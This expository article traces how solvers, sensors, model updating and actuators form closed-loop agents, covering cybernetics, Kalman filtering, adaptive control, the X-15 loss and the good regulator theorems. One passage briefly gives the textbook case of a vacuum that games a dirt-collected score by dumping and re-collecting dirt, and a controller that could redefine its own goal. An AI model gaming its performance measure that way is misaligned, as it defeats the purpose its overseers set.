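# How Solvers, Sensors, Model Updating and Actuators Combine into Autonomous Agents

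## The parts of the loop and what each one adds

An autonomous agent, in the engineering sense, is a machine or program that repeatedly senses its surroundings, works out what to do and does it, with no person carrying out the steps in between. A thermostat is a very simple example, and a driverless taxi is a complicated one. Many complicated agents are built around an optimisation routine, a procedure that searches possible actions for the one that scores best on some measure. The routine is ordinary mathematical software that, on its own, only returns an answer, and the parts around it determine what happens to that answer.

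An older route planner takes a start and a destination from a driver, searches a road map for the quickest route, prints it and stops. If a road on the route has closed that morning, the program cannot detect it, so the driver has to notice the barrier and perhaps run the program again. Mattingley and Boyd (2009), in *Automatic Code Generation for Real-Time Convex Optimization*, call this the advisory use of optimisation. The program may take seconds, or hours on a very large problem, and may occasionally return a bad answer, because a person checks the answer before acting on it. In embedded optimisation, the routine runs inside a larger automatic system and works on new data as it arrives. It often has to meet a fixed deadline of milliseconds, and no person checks its answers before the system uses them.

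Connecting the planner to a car moves it from the advisory role to the embedded one. The car needs a way to find out where it is, a way to turn an answer into movement, and some rule for running the search again when things have changed. (A real car runs several searches at different levels, from the choice of streets down to the angle of the wheels, but one is enough to show the parts.)

### What the parts are

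The objective is the quantity a system is designed to minimise or maximise, which for the route planner is travel time. Engineers also write it as a cost function, a formula that gives better choices lower numbers. Mattingley and Boyd state the general problem as minimising F₀(x, a) subject to Fᵢ(x, a) ≤ 0 and Hᵢ(x, a) = 0. Here x stands for the choices, a for the data of the particular case (today's start, destination and traffic), F₀ for the objective, and the other functions for the constraints, such as one-way streets. A solver is an algorithm that takes the data a and either finds a best x or establishes that none exists, because the constraints contradict one another or the cost can fall without end. This definition doesn't mention sensors or vehicles, so the same solver could serve both the printing planner and the car, which differ in where a comes from and where x goes.

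In the car, part of a comes from sensors. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes sensors as devices that convert stimuli into percepts, the signals that the controlling program receives. Sensors can be noisy or broken, and even an accurate reading may fit several different situations. The program needs to know the state, which is the set of facts about the car and its surroundings, such as position and speed, that let it predict what comes next. State estimation means inferring the present state from imperfect readings. For instance, a single video frame may not show whether an older car in front is braking or merely has its tail lights on, but two successive frames can show the lamps coming on, so a program that stores the previous frame can estimate whether the car is braking.

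The model is what the system uses to predict the next state from the present state and an action. It includes both how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car draws closer) and what the system's own actions do (turning the wheel clockwise turns the car right). Model updating means changing the model's parameters or structure because its predictions were wrong.

An actuator is a device or channel through which a system changes its surroundings, such as a brake, a motor or a software command to a shop's website. The effect may differ from what was commanded. In Poole and Mackworth's examples, a robot told to travel east at 1 metre per second may go only roughly east at roughly that speed, and a household shopping program may order 12 rolls of toilet paper from a shop that has run out. In *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter from an earlier edition, they write that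 an agent controls only the message it sends to its actuators.

These parts form a closed loop when the system senses the results of an action and those results affect its next action. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, defines a closed loop as two systems that influence each other in a cycle, here the controller and the thing it controls. If the cycle is broken at any point, the loop is open. The printing planner runs in an open loop unless the driver is counted as part of the system.

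With everything in place, the system repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the present state from the latest readings, the previous estimate and the last command.
2. Search for the commands that give the lowest predicted cost, using the model to predict and respecting the limits on what the actuators can do.
3. Send the first of those commands to the actuators.
4. Sense again, and compare the reading with what the model predicted.
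5. Change the model if the two disagree, and return to the first step.

The second step picks the commands u₀, u₁, … that minimise the sum of the costs c(xₖ, uₖ), where x₀ = x̂ is the estimated state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ; θ) is the next state the model predicts, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The sum usually covers a limited stretch of the future, called the horizon, which moves forward each time the loop repeats. The first step changes x̂ and the fifth changes θ.

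*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes much the same cycle for artificial systems that act in the physical world. It allows some responses to bypass the model, so a gripper may tighten directly when an object begins to slip. It notes that conventional automation has long used feedback, and argues that newer systems differ by degree, in how well they keep the loop going when conditions differ from what the designers anticipated.

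### Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent

The standard textbook definition of an agent requires much less than the five steps. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. This requires neither a solver nor a model. A program with the single rule "if the car in front brakes, brake" is an agent, which Russell and Norvig call a simple reflex agent. Much ordinary software also qualifies, since they count keystrokes as sensory input and a display on a screen as action. Read literally, the definition includes the route planner that prints a route and stops.

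Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, and they do not claim that it sorts the world into agents and everything else. They remark that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Whether a solver in a closed loop is an agent in some stronger sense came into dispute between 2012 and 2022.

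Their definition of a rational agent comes closer to the loop. A rational agent selects the action that it can expect to score highest on a performance measure, given any history of percepts and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The performance measure scores states of the environment, and choosing one is harder than it looks. If a designer scores a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, the machine can raise its score by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment works better, because the owner wants a clean floor.

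Scoring the actual state of the environment also matters because a system scored on its internal estimate could do perfectly by holding a false one. A real controller, however, can compute only with its estimate, which becomes a practical problem as soon as a sensor is inaccurate.

### A cart that must travel from 0 to 10

A small example shows what each part adds. A cart starts at 0 on a straight track and must reach 10. Each command is a number u that moves the cart from position x to x + b·u. The model has the correct form, but its value for b, written b̂, is 1, while the true b is 0.5, perhaps because the cart carries a heavier load than its builders expected. The objective is to minimize the distance remaining after the next move, and the solution under this model is u = (10 − x)/b̂.

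In an open loop, the system acts only once. It computes u = 10, and the cart moves 5 and stays there. The solver's command is correct for the cart described in the model.

With the loop closed and the model unchanged, the sensor reads 5 after the first move, the solver returns u = 5, and the cart moves to 7.5. The next moves take it to 8.75 and 9.375. Each move covers half the remaining distance, so the cart gets arbitrarily close to 10 without reaching it. According to FBSwiki, one of the chief benefits of feedback is that a correction computed from the gap between actual and desired values keeps a system near its intended operation even when the parameters governing its behaviour have changed. But because the model is never corrected, it wrongly predicts at every step that the cart will reach 10.

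The last version uses that discrepancy to update its estimate. A command of 10 produced a movement of 5, so the system sets b̂ = 5/10 = 0.5. The solver then returns u = 5/0.5 = 10, and the cart reaches 10 on its second move. One observation is enough here only because the example has a single unknown and a noiseless sensor.

Correcting the model helps more when b̂ is too small than when it is too large. Let the true b be 2.5, with b̂ still at 1. The first command sends the cart to 25. Re-solving without correction then gives u = −15, which takes it to −12.5, and the next command takes it to 43.75. In general, each move multiplies the remaining error by 1 − b/b̂, which is −1.5 here. The cart settles only if b/b̂ lies between 0 and 2; at exactly 2 it moves back and forth between 0 and 20 forever. With b = 2.5, feedback does worse than a single blind move, which would have left the cart at 25.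 FBSwiki lists this kind of instability among the drawbacks of feedback. The correcting version also overshoots to 25 on its first move, but it then estimates b = 2.5 from the result, computes u = −6 and lands on 10. If the track ended at 20, the cart would reach the end before the model could be corrected.

If b is 0.5 again but the cart's sensor reads 1 too high, the reading at the start is 1 and the solver commands a movement of 9. Without correction, the cart moves to 4.5, 6.75 and 7.875 and settles towards 9, where the sensor reads 10. With correction, it reaches the same wrong position on the second move and stops. Model updating cannot detect the fault, because a constant offset cancels when the system subtracts one reading from the next. The readings for the first move go from 1 to 5.5, which gives the correct distance of 4.5. When the cart is at 9, the cost calculated from the sensor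 reading is zero. Detecting the offset would require a second source of information, such as a mark on the track.

In the final case, the sensor works again, but the motor accepts no command larger than 4, so each move covers at most 2. The correcting version now needs five moves to arrive. Its better model makes no difference until the fifth, because both it and the uncorrected version send commands of at least 4 on each of the first four moves.

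| Conditions | Act once | Re-solve, model fixed | Re-solve and correct the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True b = 0.5 | 5 | 5, 7.5, 8.75, … towards 10 | 5, 10 |
| True b = 2.5 | 25 | 25, −12.5, 43.75, … diverges | 25, 10 |
| b = 0.5, sensor reads 1 too high | 4.5 | 4.5, 6.75, 7.875, … towards 9 | 4.5, 9 |
| b = 0.5, commands limited to 4 | 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 9.5, … towards 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

Each part fails in its own way, and repairing one does little to fix another. A wrong model makes the cart slow or unstable, a biased sensor brings it to the wrong spot, and a weak motor slows it down however well the other parts work. The objective can also be wrong. If someone types 12 instead of 10, the correcting cart travels to 12 in two moves, and nothing in its readings indicates a mistake. Even a sound solver may find no solution. If the cart must arrive in one move under the limit of 4, the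 constraints contradict each other and the solver returns no command, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the cart should do in that case.

Faults can also spread from one part to the next. For example, a limit in the actuator can corrupt the model even when the correction step's arithmetic is right. Suppose the motor limits every command to 4 in either direction, but the correction step uses the command the solver issued. The first command is 10, the cart moves 2, and the correction step sets b̂ to 0.2. The solver therefore issues a command of 40, the cart moves another 2, and b̂ falls to 0.05. The cart still reaches 10 on the fifth move, but by then b̂ is 1/120. If the target then changes to 9, the solver issues a command of −120, the motor delivers −4, and the cart overshoots to 8.

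### Correcting the state, correcting the model and retraining

State estimation and model updating are easy to confuse because both start from a difference between a prediction and a reading. When the cart's model predicts 10 and the sensor gives 5, state estimation corrects the estimated position to 5, while model updating changes the model to predict that a command of 10 moves this cart 5. The version that re-solves with a fixed model does only state estimation, so it always starts its next search from the right place but then always falls short.

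State estimation can require a model of its own. Suppose the model has the correct value for the cart, b = b̂ = 1, and the sensor is accurate but its readings arrive one move late. If the system treats each reading as the present position, it sends 10 at the start, receives the old reading of 0, and sends 10 again, so the cart ends up at 20. The cart then moves through 20, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 20 and never settles. *Physical AI* warns that a correct estimate may be useless for control if it comes too late, as in this example. The estimator can correct for the delay, without changing any parameter of the model, by adding the movement predicted for the last command to the old reading. This gives 0 + 10 = 10, and the system stops the cart at the target.

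Revising the model is sometimes the wrong response. Suppose that b really is 1 and that somebody holds the cart back during its first move, so it only reaches 5. The version with a fixed model sends 5 and arrives on the second move. The correcting version infers b̂ = 0.5, sends 10 and overshoots to 15. It then restores b̂ to 1 and returns, arriving on the third move. A system that corrects its model cannot tell from one discrepancy whether the model is wrong or something unusual has happened once, so it needs a policy for how much weight to give each discrepancy.

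Russell and Norvig separate the two functions in their design for an automated taxi. One function uses the model, without changing it, to update the taxi's internal description of the traffic. The other, a learning element, changes the model. When the taxi brakes on a wet road and observes how much it slows, the learning element can revise the program's information about the brakes, which changes every plan that involves braking. A taxi made of fixed rules would need many of them rewritten. Russell and Norvig also insist that the standard by which the learning element judges performance should stay fixed and outside the agent's reach. If the cart's correction step could change the target as well as b̂, it could meet the target at once by making the cart's present position the goal.

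The model updating described so far happens while the system is at work, but much of what people call learning happens between periods of work. Mattingley and Boyd described this arrangement in 2009 in statistical and machine-learning applications that were starting to run in real time, such as spam filtering and web search. Optimisation over long time scales produced a set of weights, and the program in use typically did little more than compute a weighted sum with them. Mattingley and Boyd could imagine applications that would update the weights rapidly in operation. In 2026, *Physical AI* still describes updating during work and learning between periods of work as separate. It distinguishes three nested scales of feedback: real-time motor control, revising plans during a task, and a slowest loop in which data from deployed machines pass through offline storage and simulation before they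 change what the machines have learned.

For the cart, retraining might mean that engineers collect the day's commands and movements, fit b̂ = 0.5 to them overnight and install the new value. On the first day, each move covers half the remaining distance to 10. On the second day, the cart reaches 10 in one move. If the load then grows again and b drops to 0.25, the cart goes back to halving the distance until the next retraining, whereas a cart that corrects its model in operation would need one extra move. Retraining overnight does let the engineers test the new value before the cart uses it. A cart that corrects its own model uses each new value at the next command, including the bad one it inferred while somebody was holding it back.

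## Feedback, estimation and self-correcting controllers, 1943 to 1985

Closed loops existed long before anyone had a solver or a numerical model to put in them. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate an enemy aircraft's track to where it would be when a shell arrived. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

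### Purpose as negative feedback

Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), they call active behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock is made for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because it works towards no final condition. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. The torpedo uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and steers to reduce that error, an arrangement engineers call negative feedback.

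In the same paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues explained how such a machine can miss. Suppose it steers by the light of a moving target and swings too far to one side. The light then drives it back more strongly, it swings too far the other way, and the oscillations grow. The researchers compared this to the way the hands of patients with disease of the cerebellum shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. The cart with an unexpectedly strong motor diverged for the same reason.

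Their account requires neither a model nor a search. They studied only inputs and outputs and ignored internal structure, so the torpedo qualifies whether or not anything inside it represents the effect of its rudder. They had a class for predictive behaviour, such as a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be, but they gave no procedure for making the prediction. The definition also does not require comparing several possible actions and picking the best, so a fixed rule that turns the rudder in proportion to the error satisfies it.

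### Bellman's recursion and the linear-quadratic regulator

The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out a general method for making that comparison in the 1950s. Suppose that each action u in state x costs c(x, u) and leads to the state f(x, u). Let Vₖ(x) be the lowest total cost that any plan can achieve from state x at step k until the end of the task. Bellman's recursion is:

Vₖ(x) = min over u of [c(x, u) + Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u))]

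A best plan consists of a first action followed by a best plan from wherever that action leads, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If the system has 1,000 possible states, this method evaluates only 10 × 1,000 × 20 = 200,000 combinations of action, state and step. It also produces a best action for every state at every step, so a system knocked off course can look up its next action without searching again.

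The table can become impractically large, since six state variables with 100 values each give 10¹² states. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. His equation still underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) gives the version that evaluates a fixed policy π, V^π(s) = E[R + γV^π(s′)], where R is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. A program can estimate these values from observed transitions without being given f.

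If the next state is a linear function of the present state and the command, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, and the cost is quadratic, then Vₖ is quadratic at every step and can be described by a single matrix of coefficients instead of a table. The result is the linear-quadratic regulator, whose theory Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960.

In the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, x is the distance from a target and u is the command. The penalty is x² + u² at each step, plus x² at the end. With one move left, the best command minimises x² + u² + (x + u)², which gives u = −0.5x and a total penalty of 1.5x². With two moves left, the last term becomes 1.5(x + u)², so the best command is u = −0.6x and the total penalty is 1.6x². With three moves left, the multiplier is 0.615, and as the number of moves grows it settles at 0.618. It stays below 1 because the objective penalises effort as well as distance.

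For a long task, the designer can use the limiting value throughout. In the general case the command is u = −Lx, with L = (R + BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSA, where Q and R are the weights on state and effort and S solves the Riccati equation S = Q + AᵀSA − AᵀSB(R + BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSA. The designer does all the optimisation in advance, and the running controller only multiplies the state by −L. This works only if the actuators can deliver every command the formula produces. If the motor in the example accepts no command larger than 4 in magnitude, it cannot carry out u = −0.618x from a distance of 10, and the optimal command is no longer a fixed multiple of x.

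### The Kalman filter

The regulator's formula uses the state x, but sensors supply only noisy readings. In 1960 Kalman published a filter that estimates the state step by step. Suppose a vehicle's model places it 10 m from a mark, with a variance (average squared error) of 4, so a typical error is 2 m. A sensor then gives 12 m, with a variance of 1. The filter weights the difference between the two by K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and moves the estimate to 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 m. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, lower than that of the model or the sensor alone. If the sensor's variance were 16, the weight would be only 0.2 and the estimate would move to 10.4 m.

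Next the vehicle receives a command to advance 5 m. The filter predicts a position of 16.6 m. If wheel slip adds 1 to the variance, the variance rises to 1.8. A second reading of 16 m then has a weight of 1.8/2.8 = 0.64, and the estimate becomes 16.2 m. With several state variables, matrices replace these numbers, and the filter can estimate quantities that no sensor measures. For instance, it can infer speed from position readings because the model links the two.

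The variance depends only on the model and the noise levels, not on the readings, so a designer can compute the weights beforehand, as for the regulator. In *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (1961), Kalman and Bucy derived the continuous-time version, a Riccati-type differential equation whose solution completely specifies the optimal filter. The filter resembles the regulator so closely that the two can produce the same number. For a position that drifts randomly with variance 1 per step and a sensor whose noise has variance 1, the filter's weight settles at 0.618, which is also the regulator's multiplier in the example above.

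### The separation principle

Engineers can combine the two designs by feeding the estimate into the regulator, so that u = −Lx̂. In the lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) writes the combination as a copy of the model that runs inside the controller. The controller's commands drive this copy, and sensor readings correct it.

According to the separation principle, no other controller achieves a lower expected cost under certain conditions. The dynamics must be linear, with known coefficients. Disturbances and sensor errors must be Gaussian (following the bell curve), add to the signals, and be unaffected by the commands. The cost must be quadratic, the commands must have no limits, and the controller must have access to all its past readings and commands. One team can then compute L without knowing how good the sensors are, while another computes K without knowing the objective.

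The reason is that the expected value of x² equals x̂² plus the variance of the estimation error. Commands change x̂ but not the variance, because the controller knows what it commanded and allows for the predicted effect. The variance therefore adds a fixed amount that no command can reduce, which leaves the regulator's problem with x̂ in place of x.

A camera that measures distance better at close range violates one of the conditions for designing the filter and the regulator separately. Driving closer improves the estimate, so the best command depends partly on how much it would improve the estimate. A wrong coefficient in the model violates another condition. John Doyle showed in 1978 that a regulator and a filter, each optimal for the assumed model, can form a loop that an arbitrarily small error in the model makes unstable.

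### Recursive least squares and what feedback hides

Designers often cannot measure every coefficient in advance. Kungurtsev and colleagues describe a care robot with a new type of propulsion system that produces a small gyroscopic effect. The robot's makers have not fully identified this effect, so the robot has to learn it while it works. The standard tool for linear models is recursive least squares, which updates the parameters after each observation instead of refitting all the data.

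Suppose that a command u makes a winch move its load by y = b·u plus noise of variance 1, and that nobody knows b. The algorithm stores an estimate b̂ and a measure of its uncertainty, P. After each movement it computes:

K = Pu / (λ + Pu²)

b̂ ← b̂ + K(y − b̂u)

P ← (1 − Ku)P / λ

With λ = 1, this is the Kalman filter's arithmetic applied to a parameter instead of a position. Suppose b̂ = 1 and P = 1, and a command of 2 moves the load by 1.2. The predicted movement was 2 and K is 0.4, so b̂ falls to 0.68, while P falls to 0.2. If another command of 2 moves the load by 0.9, K is only 0.22 and b̂ falls to 0.58. Each observation makes the estimate harder to shift. This gives the winch a rule for weighting discrepancies, which the cart lacked. A command of zero makes K zero, so the winch's estimate of b doesn't change.

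When λ is below 1, the algorithm gradually discounts old data, so it can follow a changing parameter. As a side effect, P grows while the winch stands idle, by about 5 per cent per step if λ = 0.95. After 50 idle steps, P is 13 times its old value, and one odd movement shifts b̂ nearly three times as far as it would have before the pause.

Feedback can also make it impossible to determine the parameters from the data. Åström considers the system y(t) = a·y(t − 1) + b·u(t − 1) + e(t) under the fixed rule u(t) = −k·y(t). Because the command is always the same multiple of the reading, every pair â = a + αk and b̂ = b + α fits the data equally well, for any number α. In his example, the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, with k = 0.2. The pairs (0.8, 0) and (0.7, −0.5) fit just as well, so nobody can tell from the data whether the actuator works, does nothing or works in reverse.

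A rule that uses the previous reading, such as u(t) = −0.32·y(t − 1), removes this exact ambiguity, and so does adding a command that does not come from the feedback. Engineers call an input persistently exciting when it varies enough to separate the parameters. In Åström's classification, a step has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2, which roughly means that a step varies enough to determine one coefficient of the response and a sine wave enough to determine two.

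### Self-tuning regulators

Teams of engineers did this work before controllers could do it themselves. Åström's slides describe a project that IBM and the Billerud paper company began in April 1963, to regulate the weight and moisture of paper by computer. The engineers ran experiments on the plant, fitted a model and designed a controller from it. The system reached full operation in September 1966 after about 40 person-years of effort. Improvements of 1 per cent were valuable enough to justify such work.

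Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, combined model fitting and regulator design in one algorithm. At each step, the algorithm updates a model by least squares, computes the regulator that would minimise the variance of the output if that model were correct, and applies the resulting command. They analysed systems with one input, one output and constant but unknown parameters.

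*On Self-Tuning Regulators* proves that if the least-squares estimates converge, the controller becomes the one an engineer would compute from the true parameters, even though the estimates are biased.

Wrong estimates can give the right controller. Suppose yₜ₊₁ = 0.9yₜ + 0.5uₜ + eₜ₊₁ − 0.5eₜ, where y is the deviation in the paper's weight, u is the command and e is a random disturbance with variance 1. No controller can cancel eₜ₊₁ before it occurs, so the best achievable output is yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁, with a variance of 1. The command uₜ = −0.8yₜ achieves this. An engineer who knows the coefficients 0.9 and 0.5 exactly but ignores the leftover effect of the previous disturbance would choose uₜ = −1.8yₜ and get a variance of 1.25.

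Suppose the self-tuner fits yₜ₊₁ = âyₜ + 0.5uₜ, with the 0.5 held fixed to keep the example short. Its estimate â can settle at 0.4 even though the true value is 0.9, and it still produces the command that minimizes the output variance, uₜ = −0.8yₜ. Least squares stops adjusting when its prediction errors no longer correlate with yₜ. The controller always chooses the command that makes the prediction zero, so the prediction error equals the next output. The estimate therefore settles when successive outputs are uncorrelated, which happens exactly when the variance is lowest. The model is adequate for minimizing variance but would mislead an engineer who used it for another purpose.

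### Certainty equivalence and dual control

The self-tuner computes its commands as if its estimates were the true values, an approach control theorists call certainty equivalence. Using the state estimate this way is optimal under the conditions of the separation principle, but doing the same with an estimate of an unknown parameter that multiplies the command need not be optimal.

Suppose that the winch must move its load 10 m and that b has an estimated value b̂ = 0.5 with variance P = 0.25. Certainty equivalence gives u = 10/0.5 = 20. The expected squared miss is then 0.25 × 20² = 100, the same as if the winch did nothing. The command that minimises the expected squared miss is u = b̂ × 10/(b̂² + P) = 10. It moves the load an expected 5 m and halves the expected squared miss to 50.

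But caution can prevent learning. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, because someone may have wired the motor backwards. Its average is 0, so the cautious formula gives a command of 0. The load doesn't move, the controller learns nothing about b, and the formula gives 0 at every later step. A trial command of 1 would move the load half a metre one way or the other. This raises the expected squared miss from 100 to 100.25, but it reveals the motor's direction, so the next command can bring the load to its target.

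In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this double role of a command, which he called dual control. An action steers the system and also produces information that later actions can use. In principle, Bellman's recursion finds the right balance between the two. The designer adds b̂ and P to the state and computes Vₖ(x, b̂, P), which accounts for how a command that lowers P will improve later control. In practice the curse of dimensionality returns, because even a single unknown parameter adds two variables to the table. Designers therefore mostly kept certainty equivalence and added small test signals when the data became uninformative.

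### The loss of X-15-3 and the Rohrs counterexamples

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before most of this theory existed. In a supersonic aircraft, the same elevator movement has very different effects at different speeds and altitudes. Åström calls the 1950s and 1960s "the brave era", when engineers had an idea, simulated it and flew it without much analysis.

H. Schuck of Honeywell explained his company's approach in 1959. The pilot's command goes to a reference model that responds as the designers want the aircraft to, and the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's drives the elevator. If the gain, the strength of this correction, is high enough, the aircraft follows the model regardless of how effective the elevator is. But a constant high gain is dangerous because it can cause instability. For example, an ordinary linear controller for k/(s(s + 1)²), a textbook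 process that Åström uses, becomes unstable once k exceeds 2. Honeywell's design therefore applied full correction in one direction or the other and used separate logic to adjust its strength, without updating an explicit model of the aircraft.

Honeywell's MH-96 autopilot used this method in the X-15 rocket plane. On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 drifted off its heading near the top of its flight and then went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but a violent pitching oscillation followed and the aircraft broke up during re-entry, killing him.

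The autopilot's role remains in dispute. In NASA's account, the unnoticed heading error started the sequence, and the MH-96 then prolonged the oscillation because it failed to lower its gain as the air thickened. In his slides, Åström attributes the crash to the autopilot alone and describes the opposite fault, logic that "did not increase gain fast enough". He refers to a 2010 re-examination of the flight by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky. In both explanations, the gain failed to follow a change in the aircraft's response.

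Theorists tried to prove that such behaviour could not occur. In Åström's first-order example, the plant is dy/dt = −ay + bu and the controller is u = θ₁r − θ₂y, where r is the pilot's command. The adjustment rules are dθ₁/dt = −γre and dθ₂/dt = γye, where e is the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A positive quantity built from e and the parameter errors changes at the rate −aₘe², where aₘ is the reference model's decay rate. Since this quantity never increases, the error dies away, though the parameters may not reach their true values. Several groups published stability proofs for wider classes of systems in 1979 and 1980.

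Charles Rohrs and colleagues soon showed how much these proofs depended on an exact match between the assumed and the real plant. Their best-known example, published in full in 1985, combined a slow first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), with a fast part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), that the designer had left out. The slow part alone is stable at any feedback gain θ₂, but the complete plant becomes unstable when θ₂ exceeds about 17. They found that sine-wave commands at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance at any frequency, could make the adjustment rule raise the gain without limit. Even a constant disturbance was enough, because the error never settled at zero and the rule kept accumulating the product of the error and y.

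This happened because the proofs, though valid, relied on assumptions that the plant, like nearly all real plants, did not meet. Engineers responded with rules that stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, confine the parameters to a safe range, or pull them back towards nominal values. Each rule loses some accuracy in the ideal case but protects against dynamics that the model omits.

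### Must a good regulator contain a model?

The torpedo of 1943 needed no explicit model, whereas the controllers of Kalman and Åström had one. In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that good regulation requires a model. Their theorem is much narrower than the title.

Conant and Ashby consider a system in some state s and a regulator that gives a response r, which together determine an outcome z. They call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes spread, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator gives one definite response to each state, r = h(s).

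A regulator that responds to the state s sometimes in a way that leads to z₁ and sometimes in a way that leads to z₂ cannot be optimal, because always choosing whichever of these outcomes is already more common overall would concentrate the outcomes and lower the entropy. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of them.

Conant and Ashby call the mapping h a model, but it predicts nothing. It can be constant if one response works in every state. They also judge a regulator only by the entropy of the outcomes, regardless of which outcome occurs. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly 45 °C all year counts as a perfect regulator because the temperature has zero entropy. The theorem therefore shows that a regulator of this kind should not act at random, but not that it needs a model that predicts the next state.

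John Wentworth raised objections of this sort in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger statement under different assumptions. His regulator must store a summary of its observations before it receives one of many possible tasks. If the range of tasks is wide enough, the smallest sufficient summary must contain the full probability distribution of the system's state given the observations. This result depends on the variety of tasks, as does the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues on general agents and world models.

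In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its inputs. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple devices with no apparent model. However, the model belongs to the observer's interpretation and need not correspond to any separate part of the machine.

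Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle, from 1976, applies to linear systems. It concerns regulators that drive the error to zero despite an outside signal, such as a steady wind, and keep doing so after small changes in the system's parameters. Francis and Wonham proved that such a regulator must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signal.

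Suppose a wind pushes a vehicle sideways by 1 unit per step, so that xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + 1, where x is the distance from the centre of the lane and u is the steering correction. The rule u = −0.5x leaves the vehicle at x = 2, where the correction balances the wind. Adding a fixed correction of −1 brings it to the centre, but if the steering loses a tenth of its effect, the vehicle settles at x = 0.22. An integrator removes this error by storing a number w and adding 0.1x to it at every step. The controller then uses u = −0.5x − w. Because w can stop changing only when x is zero, the vehicle returns to the centre at full or reduced steering strength.

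The integrator models the wind only in a very limited sense. With no error coming in, it follows the rule w ← w, which also describes a constant wind. A gust that varies as a sine wave would require an internal oscillator of the same frequency. The principle doesn't require a model of the vehicle or a search over possible actions, and the fixed correction shows that even the model of the wind is unnecessary if the parameters never change.

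### Learning tyre forces while driving, 2025 and 2026

A controller that searches over actions needs to predict their effects. For a car near the limit of its grip, the tyre forces are the hardest effects to predict. They change with temperature, wear, tyre pressure and road surface. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) extends a 2025 vehicle model so that it learns these forces while the car is moving. The controller solves for a new plan every few hundredths of a second, using the latest version of the model.

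They keep a physical model f for the parts that hardly change, such as the car's mass and the distances to its axles, and add a learned correction g:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + B·g(zₖ)

The matrix B restricts the correction to the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turn. The input z consists of three quantities, the slip angles of the front and rear tyres and the commanded torque, whereas earlier models of this type used five. The function g is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In conditions the car has not yet encountered, the correction returns to zero and the prediction comes from the physical model alone.

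An ordinary Gaussian process becomes much slower as data accumulate. Li and colleagues divide the physically possible range of z into small cells and store at most ten observations in each. A new observation can replace the least informative one in its cell, so each update affects only that cell and takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. The method also avoids the fading memory of recursive least squares, because data from one driving condition do not replace data from another.

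They tested the system on an electric chassis on a 579-metre concrete track. With the physical model alone, a lap took 60.12 seconds. Ten laps with learning cut this to 55.72 seconds and raised the highest sideways acceleration from 0.68 to 0.80 g. In a standard double lane change at 14 metres per second, the chassis hit cones when it used the physical model. After learning from less than ten seconds of data from that run, it completed the manoeuvre without hitting any.

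They also tried two manoeuvres that the learning system had not encountered, a sharper lane change and hard braking from 14 to 5 metres per second during a swerve into the next lane. A correction learned from less than 60 seconds of racing data let the chassis complete both, while the physical model alone failed in both. Li and colleagues describe only one run per controller for each manoeuvre, and they ran all the tests on the same type of surface. The results show that the system can quickly correct a model that was wrong from the start, but they don't show how the car would handle a change of surface, such as from dry concrete to ice.

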